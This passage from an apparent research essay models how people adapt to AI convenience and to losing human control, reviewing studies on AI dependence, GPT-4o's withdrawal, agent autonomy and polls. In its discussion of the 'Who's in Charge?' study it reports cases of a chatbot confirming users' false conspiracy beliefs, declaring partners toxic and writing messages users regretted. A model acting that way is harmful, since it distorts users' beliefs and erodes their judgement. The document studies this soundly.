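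| Both new levels | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | −2.5 |

If her new levels of convenience and control both feel normal, going back scores −2.5. If she still compares her control with the old level, going back scores −1.5, which is higher because regaining control would end a loss she feels every day. The score is still negative because she now counts on the convenience and would feel its absence as a loss, so she can refuse to go back even though she resents the arrangement.

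This happens quickly when she adapts faster to gains than to losses. If θ is again 0.3 for convenience and 0.8 for control, then after one period she has got used to 70% of the convenience but only 20% of the loss of control, and going back scores −1.25.

Kőszegi and Rabin prove a general version of this result for outcomes that involve no risk. If a loss-averse person is willing to leave her reference point for an alternative, she will strictly prefer the alternative once it has become her reference point. So if she would accept an exchange, she wouldn't want to undo it after getting used to both sides of it. Gain-seekers have a much weaker reason not to undo an exchange. With λ = 0.5, undoing the same exchange scores only −0.25 once both levels feel normal.

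The felt loss still matters if she learns she made a mistake. Suppose she discovers that the control she gave up is worth 2 units to her, not 1. If only the convenience feels normal, regaining control is worth 6, which is more than the 4.5 she would give up, so she goes back. If she has also got used to having less control, regaining it is worth only 4, and she stays. Discontent can therefore lead her to undo a bad exchange, even though it looks pointless while the exchange seems fair.

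Expecting to return to the old arrangement could also make returning easier. Suppose she takes on the AI system for a three-month trial and fully expects to go back afterward. On Kőszegi and Rabin's view, both of her reference points stay where they were, so going back scores 0 instead of −2.5. This wouldn't happen if her reference points followed what she had experienced during the trial.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for whole societies. Limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and the more people have to give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the limits. Their argument rests on competition and would hold even if nobody were loss averse. Reference points add to the difficulty, because people mind giving up a benefit they already rely on more than they would have minded refusing it.

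### Observations that could separate the views

Researchers could test the views with the same kind of panel study as for prices, using changes in convenience and control that people value about equally.

| View of the reference point | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It follows recent expectations | Discontent rises when people learn that they will lose control, and those with long warning feel little further loss when it happens | People warned a year ahead feel as much loss on the day as people with no warning |
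| It trails behind experience | Discontent is greater when control falls faster, lasts while it falls, and fades gradually afterwards | Discontent disappears while control is still falling steadily, or within days of a large loss |
| It rises after gains more readily than it falls after losses | People see a new convenience as normal well before they see an equally valuable loss of control as normal | Both come to feel normal at the same speed, or the loss does so sooner |

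To support the last view, the complaint about control would have to fade more slowly than the pleasure of convenience, not just be stronger.

If people don't complain, researchers could unexpectedly give some control back, for example by letting people review and reverse decisions that an AI system had been making alone. People who had come to see having less control as normal, or had grown up with it, should feel this as a gain. People who had never experienced control as separate from convenience should mostly notice the extra work.

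## Are the conveniences of AI quickly taken for granted?

The example assumes that the shop owner gets used to most of each new convenience within one period. That assumption is hard to check, because people may object to losing AI even if their reference point hasn't moved. The table lists four other reasons they might object, and what else should be true if each reason is the right one.

| Why a user minds losing AI | What else should be true |
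|---|---|
| Her reference point has moved | She minds more than a newcomer who finds AI equally useful |
| She has lost skill | She does worse without AI than before she started using it |
| AI is simply a better tool | A newcomer who knows what it can do wants it just as much |
| She is attached to one AI model | An equally capable replacement doesn't satisfy her |
| Her employer now demands more | She minds much less if her workload goes back to what it was |

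Several of these can be true of the same person.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. It began a second study that August with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

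METR (2026) reported that the results, from more than 800 tasks, were unreliable because so many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had not allowed AI.

Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This sounds like a shifted reference point, since walking is no slower than it was before. But a third developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which may just be a sensible preference for a better tool. METR paid by the hour, so doing such a task without AI would have earned this developer about $1,000 instead of $100, but an experienced programmer may have better uses for the other 18 hours.

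METR thinks the main cause is that developers now expect AI to save them more time. It had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made some less willing to take part. Demands from employers are a less likely explanation, because the developers chose their own tasks. Attachment to one model doesn't explain much either, since METR didn't allow any AI for these tasks.

If AI saved developers little time, their reluctance to work without it would be stronger evidence that their reference point had moved. In the second study, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, and either result could be due to chance. But the developers probably didn't submit the tasks that AI helps with most, so the true savings may be much larger. METR also didn't track how each person's willingness to work without AI changed. The ten who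 took part in both studies must still have been willing to do some of their work without it.

### The payment people want for giving up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much people would need to be paid to go without the tools.

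| Survey | Sample | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 502 | not reported | $0.52 |
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $98.00 | $3.39 |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $124.50 | $11.48 |

The article also gives the July 2025 median as $2.27 in two places. The questions were hypothetical, but taken at face value, the answers mean that half of users would accept about $11 to give up AI for a month. That is hard to square with the idea that most people feel they can't do without it. A minority value it far more, and 12% turned down even $500.

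The payments people want for giving up AI have risen, but adaptation can explain only part of this. Suppose AI is worth $10 a month to someone in itself, with η = 1 and λ = 2. While she still compares her life with what it was before AI, she would give it up for $10 a month. Once having AI feels normal, giving it up would feel like a loss, and she would want $15. The median payment more than tripled between July 2025 and March 2026, and λ would have to be at least 5 for adaptation alone to triple it. Adaptation could produce the 27% rise in the mean, but AI also improved over those eight months, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that is the likely reason.

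Payments can also fall as people adapt. If λ is 0.5, the same person would want $10 at first but only $7.50 once AI felt normal, because she minds losing it less than she enjoyed gaining it. With as many gain-seekers as Chapman and colleagues found, the average payment could stay flat even as nearly everyone got used to AI.

The surveys used a new sample each time, so they can't show whether any individual came to value AI more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a survey from July 2026. The total value to American users had reached $183 billion a year, up from $172 billion in March, but the value per user had fallen slightly. New users may have brought the average down.

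It could be more informative to compare what people would want for giving up AI with what they would pay to get it. In the example with λ = 2, someone who has never had AI, and didn't expect to buy it, would pay at most $6.67 for it. Once she had it, but before she adapted, she would want 1.5 times that amount to give it up. After she adapted, she would want 2.25 times that amount. A growing gap between the two amounts would be good evidence that she takes AI for granted, but a gap alone doesn't show this, because there is one even before she adapts.

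Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only about giving up AI. They chose this question because users already have access, so they in effect assumed that having AI is the users' reference point. About a quarter of the March 2026 sample had a paid subscription, sometimes through work. That share is weak evidence of the maximum people would pay, because they can use many AI tools for free.

*PRISM-X* (2026) has a good method for measuring how much people would pay for AI. After talking to each of four AI models, participants name the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to it. The researchers then pick one model at random and sell access at cost price to anyone who bid at least that much. As in the trading experiment by Arkes and colleagues, participants do best by bidding their true maximum. But bids for a week with one model aren't comparable with payments for going a month without any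 AI. To measure the gap between buying and selling prices, researchers would need to ask the same people what they would pay for a service and what they would accept to give it up for the same length of time.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users could still get help from newer models throughout, so their reaction is better evidence of attachment to one model than of taking AI's convenience for granted.

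*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote of losing, without notice, a partner in a creative business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or their relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative.

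Some of these users may simply have thought GPT-4o was the better tool. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who found that the new version reasoned poorly and contradicted itself, and another who said the change felt like losing a companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment to AI companions supports interpreting the protests as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. People's reasons probably differed, and a complaint about a colder style could come from either attachment or a sensible preference.

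The timing of the posts weakly tests the expectations view. If people mostly feel a loss when they learn of it, the reaction should have been strongest just after OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January. Wu found that posts increased rapidly then but peaked around the retirement. This fits a reference point based on what people had been using. However, people may also have been posting to change the decision, as OpenAI had already reversed one withdrawal.

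Posts then gradually declined. Wu's counts don't follow individuals' feelings over time, so they can't distinguish users who adapted from those who gave up or left ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most people had evidently moved to newer models, but those who didn't pay may not have been able to choose GPT-4o, and many users may never have minded the switch.

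### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Some solved problems for about ten minutes with GPT-5, which could give them the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Others worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

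| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after losing AI / never had AI | Skipped: after losing AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment may exaggerate the difference, because people who were bad at fractions could stay in the AI group by submitting the AI's answers. The second experiment corrected this with a test beforehand, and its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

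Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing AI finish a problem in seconds changes people's reference point for how long it should take, so working alone feels like more effort. If so, people can start to take AI's speed for granted within minutes. Employers' demands played no part in this, and ten minutes is little time to become attached to a model.

Lack of practice is harder to rule out. People who had no AI from the start had just worked through several problems themselves, so they may have been better prepared for the last three. The averages imply that people who lost AI also answered a smaller share of their attempted problems correctly: about 71% against 82% in the first experiment, 79% against 83% in the second, and 83% against 90% in the third. If they found the problems harder, they had more reason to skip them, whatever their reference point.

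How people used AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%. Both groups had a fast assistant, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

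Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone how long a problem should take, so they didn't measure the reference point they propose. Three final problems are also too few to show whether people would soon have got used to working alone again.

### Days and weeks without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people's sense of a normal pace can change. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, including students and a software developer, to go without AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. Web searches that had once seemed easy now felt like too much work. One participant compared the experience to living without a dishwasher.

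Other explanations also apply to these ten people. All of them said that AI had held back their skills, and one described himself as a developer who couldn't "even catch a bug". Another's professor had told him to use AI for paperwork, and several thought they needed it to keep up with others. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again, which is sensible when the wait is only four days. Oh and colleagues chose participants partly for their dependence on AI, so the study can't show how common these reactions are.

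In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants, and participants answered repeated surveys about their lives and feelings.

Zhao and colleagues found that going without AI for two weeks had no significant effect on people's emotional state, general well-being or working time. If they had strongly felt its absence as a loss, they should have felt worse. They became slightly less lonely than the other participants (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had gone without AI was still less lonely and reported using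 AI less, although their ChatGPT records showed no clear difference in use.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that most users would be miserable without AI, but it has important limits. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who would mind most. Participants also knew beforehand that they would lose access and when they would get it back. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, this warning should have reduced the feeling of loss. The main results are also averages over the two weeks, so a bad first day or two might not show up in them.

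This study follows the same people for longer than the other studies that remove AI. But it measures how they felt, not what they considered normal, and everyone had been using ChatGPT for at least a month before it began. It therefore can't show how quickly they came to take AI for granted.

### Doctors and students without AI

A drop in performance after losing AI doesn't necessarily mean that people feel a loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the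 648 after.

Lost skill could explain this, and so could reduced attention if doctors had come to expect the AI to point out suspicious areas. Expecting its help doesn't necessarily mean they felt displeasure when it was missing. The examinations also weren't randomly assigned, so differences between patients or seasons may have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

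Using AI doesn't always leave people less able to work alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the advantage remained a week later. Such students would be useful for testing reference points, because if they disliked studying the next topic without AI more than newcomers did, lost skill would be an unlikely reason.

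### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would begin before people get used to the convenience. Researchers could give participants an AI assistant for chores that take little skill, such as sorting receipts, and keep the assistant and the workload the same throughout. Participants would start on different, randomly chosen dates, so researchers could compare newcomers, after a short demonstration, with people who had used the assistant for weeks or months. As Zhao and colleagues point out, people who don't use AI are getting harder to find, so the researchers might have to test a new kind of assistant on people who already use AI.

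Each week, participants would say how long each chore should take. With real money at stake, they would also say how much they would pay for a week with the assistant and how much they would want for giving it up. If reference points move, people should want more money to give up the assistant the longer they have had it, even though it saves them the same amount of time. In the $10 example, someone with λ = 2 who adapts halfway each week would want $12.50 after one week and $13.75 after two. The researchers would need to measure λ first, because a gain-seeker's answers should move in the opposite direction.

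On random days, the researchers would remove the assistant and record participants' mood, speed and accuracy. They would tell some participants a month ahead, to help show whether expectations soften the loss. Others would get an equally capable assistant with a different name and manner, to test for attachment. The researchers would also compare everyone's unaided work with a test from before the study, to check for lost skill.

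To test whether people adapt faster to gains than to losses, the researchers could later change the assistant so that it saves some participants ten more minutes a day and others ten fewer. They would then keep asking participants, for several months, how long the chores should take.

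## Does reduced human control keep being felt as a loss?

A person who minds having less control may still be comparing her life with a time when she had more. She may also value control in itself and miss it even after she gets used to having less. Similarly, the employee whose pay fell to $3,600 was still $400 a month poorer after her reference point had moved. So it helps to know first whether people value control for its own sake.

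### What people will give up to keep a decision

Someone may want to keep a decision only because she expects to make it well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz separated this benefit from the value of control itself in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013; final version 2014). In their experiment, one participant could choose a project herself or hand the choice to another participant, whose interests partly differed from hers. Whoever chose also decided how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The first participant stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for her to hand over the choice. At exactly that level, she should have found keeping the choice and handing it over equally attractive.

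Each option was then a lottery with known chances and prizes. The researchers also asked the same people what sure payment they would value as much as each lottery when no decision was attached. On average, the lottery from handing over the choice was worth about 17% more than the lottery from keeping it. The two would have been worth the same if people cared only about the money. So someone who could get a lottery worth $10 by deciding for herself would give up the decision only for one worth about $11.70. Most participants valued control for its own sake.

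Loss aversion may account for some of the 17%, because these participants started with the decision in their hands. With η = 1 and λ = 2, someone who wants $1.70 to give up a decision she already has would pay only about $0.76 to get it back once she was used to not having it. So people can value control for its own sake and still come to miss it much less.

The participants also handed the decision to another person, who could use it for personal gain, and people may feel differently about an AI system. *Choose Your Agent*, the study of negotiations with AI help, left it unclear whether people kept the final decision because they valued control or because they distrusted the AI. The method of Bartling and colleagues could separate the two motives. Researchers would tell people exactly how likely an AI system is to succeed, find the chance of success at which they would hand over the decision,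 and ask how much they value the lottery that results from keeping the decision and the one that results from handing it over.

### The case that less control becomes normal

If people get used to having less control, they should hand over more as they gain experience and rarely ask for it back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes something like this among users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. By default, users approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can let it act without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

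The agent also worked for longer without stopping. Half of its stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase stayed steady when Anthropic released new models, so better models are probably not the only cause. Anthropic's own staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

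*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence about more personal decisions. It covers 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI to look for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement in one of three ways.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that strangers are conspiring against the user |
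| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a partner toxic, and the user accepts the verdict |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | The user sends a partner messages that Claude wrote |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's judgement, compared with under 1% of those about software.

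Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, emphasises that users gave up control voluntarily. They asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. They also seemed to like these conversations, as those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If users had felt a loss of control at the time, we'd expect lower ratings.

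Users gave below-average ratings to conversations that contained signs that they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They resemble the shop owner who discovers that she made a bad exchange. It is hard to know how much of their regret was about control, though, because a message that ends a relationship is upsetting whoever wrote it. Users who had come to hold false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they never found out that the beliefs were false.

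The researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the rise. The rise fits the idea that people get used to deferring to AI. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. As models improved, users may also have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes, which would raise the share of worrying conversations.

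### Trust, supervision or getting used to it

People may delegate more over time for reasons unrelated to reference points. A manager who stops checking a new employee's work after six good months has learned that she doesn't need to check, rather than got used to a loss. Anthropic suggests that Claude Code users built up trust in a similar way. Some may also have wanted automatic approval from the start but only later changed the default setting.

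Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, instead says experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but over 90% of stretches still ran without interruption.

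Interruptions don't replace approvals one for one. Suppose the agent takes ten actions in each of 100 stretches of work. A user who approves each action by hand makes 1,000 decisions and interrupts 5 times. A user who has switched to automatic approval only interrupts, 9 times in total. By this count the second user exercises far less control, although someone who approves 1,000 actions without reading them doesn't exercise much control either.

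A Claude Code user who approves fewer actions herself still has control, because she can stop the agent at any time and go back to approving each one. She would lose control if her employer required automatic approval, or if she became unable to judge the agent's work.

The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, so they do not show that any one person became more comfortable with delegating. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it before they became experienced users.

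Among people who use Claude as a chatbot, experienced users delegate less. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that they attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. In Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), people who had signed up at least six months earlier handed over a whole task in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users. They more often refined work with Claude (28.2% against 24.5%) or used it to learn something (24.7% against 21.3%). They also used it more for work and less for coursework, which may account for some of the difference. Still, these figures count against the idea that people delegate more simply because they are used to AI.

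The measure in *Who's in Charge?* has a different limitation, because it defines disempowerment by whether people end up with accurate beliefs, their own value judgements and actions that fit their values. Deferring to someone else, or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS, counts only if it interferes with one of these. Someone could therefore hand over most of her decisions without counting as disempowered, provided she would have wanted the results. The study can show that people often welcome a doubtful kind of help, but it can't show how much control they regard as normal.

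Continued use does not show that people are content, because someone who relies on a convenience may keep using it while still resenting the loss of control.

### The case that the loss stays felt

Opinion polls show a good deal of unease about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

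In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five differently worded surveys and found this unease in all of them, with more negative than positive views of AI. The wording affected the size of the difference. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it, and only 9% chose the positive answer in surveys by Pew and Gallup.

Pew's results are more useful here because it has asked the same question for several years. It asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has hardly moved since, at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), even though AI has improved greatly and many more people have begun to use it.

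Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, as a majority had the year before. Most were also open to letting AI help with everyday tasks. People who want both the help and more control seem to treat convenience and control as separate, as the drift formula assumes.

Concern in Pew's surveys rose at first and then levelled off, which is roughly the path the formula gives for a steady loss of control. If people soon came to see each reduction in control as normal, their concern should have fallen between 2023 and 2026, unless the reductions were getting larger.

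Younger adults have become more negative about AI even as they have learned more about it. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. We'd expect the opposite if young people started from a lower level of control and so had less to miss. But today's 20-year-olds were at school before chatbots became common, so they may not be the generation that grows up with less control as the norm.

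### A felt loss or a fear of the future

People can give all these answers without feeling that they have lost anything. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who still has his job, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he imagined self-driving trucks running day and night. Someone who thinks the government should keep AI under human control may believe that AI is under control now.

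Many of the questions are explicitly about the future. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more people predicted that AI would affect them and society negatively than positively. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries with many daily AI users. Daily use evidently doesn't remove the fear, but people in those countries may have more to worry about, such as losing office jobs to AI.

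This reply is strong, but fear of the future can also be a present loss. If Theusch expected to drive until he was 65 and now doubts it, he has already lost something compared with what he expected, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 model the news itself hurts. But that feeling should pass once he has adjusted to the news, so several years of steady worry would require either continuing bad news or a different explanation. He may just dislike the prospect of losing his job, which doesn't require a slow-moving reference point.

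Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good now, so fear of the future explains those answers less well. But a student might answer "more harm" because of cheating, false information or data centres' energy use, so her answer doesn't measure how much control she feels she has lost.

People can want more control without feeling that they have lost any. Most people would like more money, but that doesn't mean they feel poorer than usual. Someone who never had a say in how her bank used software to judge loan applications may want one now, and if she gets it, she will feel a gain.

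Comparing people by how much they use AI can't show whether they get used to it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy AI users gave a negative answer about AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Heavy users may have got used to AI, or people who liked it from the beginning may have become heavy users. Only surveying the same people over time could separate these two explanations.

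### Which predictions the data can test

The polls are evidence against one simple prediction, that people would relax about AI in general once they were familiar with it. They are much less useful for judging the three views of how reference points move, because no respondent said what level of control felt normal.

If reference points follow expectations and people correctly expect human control to decline, their discontent should fade while control is still falling. Concern hasn't faded since 2023, but this may not count against the prediction, because AI has repeatedly surprised people over those years. A person who is surprised every few months can keep feeling losses even if her reference point follows her expectations perfectly.

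If the reference point trails, discontent should grow when people lose control faster. Pew's figure rose by only two points in the year to June 2026, which could be chance. But it's unclear whether people lost control any faster that year, since better AI models don't automatically take decisions away from anyone.

The question about speed is no better as a test. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of people said this in February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 75% said too quickly in February and about 65% said too fast in September. Opinion may have been stable, or the different answer options may hide a change.

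A stable total can also hide a lot of adaptation. Suppose 52 people in a group of 100 are more concerned than excited about AI. Over the next year, ten of the 52 get used to it and stop worrying, while ten other people lose control of a decision they cared about and start worrying. The total is still 52, although about a fifth of the people who were originally worried have adapted.

None of the data can show whether people adapt faster to gains in convenience than to losses of control. The delegation figures don't measure discontent, and the polls don't measure how quickly convenience became normal. People might also talk themselves into liking an arrangement they think they can't change, as Laurin found with bans, and this would look like adaptation in both kinds of data.

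### Asking the same people every year

A panel study could fill much of this gap. Pew and AP-NORC both draw their samples from standing panels, so they could ask the same people the same questions each year. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes another possible starting point, a survey launched in April 2026 of how people think AI is changing their work. But a survey of one company's users would miss people who avoid AI, who may mind losing control the most.

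The questions should be about particular decisions, because people's idea of "control" could change over the years. Researchers might list ten, including what to buy, how to do a task at work, whom an employer interviews and how a council sets bus routes. For each one, participants would say whether people make the decision now and whether anyone can check and reverse it. They would then say what arrangement would feel normal, what they expect in a year and what they would like. These need separate questions because someone may want to make all ten decisions but find it quite normal to make four.

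Suppose a participant starts by making all ten decisions, loses control of two a year for three years, and then keeps the remaining four. The table shows how many decisions would feel normal to her, depending on how her reference point moves.

| Year | Decisions she makes | Normal, if she foresaw the decline | Normal, if she adapts quickly (θ = 0.3) | Normal, if she adapts slowly (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
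| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

By the third year, the slow adapter is almost four decisions short of what feels normal and the fast adapter is less than one short. If the decline came as a surprise each year, a participant whose reference point follows expectations would briefly feel the loss when she heard about it. Her answers about what she expects would show whether the decline surprised her.

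Researchers shouldn't rely on participants' memories of how they felt in earlier years, because such memories proved unreliable in Stockholm. Yearly interviews could also miss adaptation that happens within weeks, so some participants should answer the same questions a week, a month and three months after an AI system takes over one of their decisions.

To test the asymmetry, the study needs to include both gains and losses of control. An employer planning to let AI set work schedules could introduce it at randomly chosen sites and, at other sites that already use such a system, give the decision back to staff. If people adapt faster to gains, staff who regain control over scheduling should come to regard the new arrangement as normal sooner than staff who lose it. The researchers should also recruit a new group of 18-year-olds each year, whose first answers would show whether people who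 grow up with AI start out regarding less control as normal.
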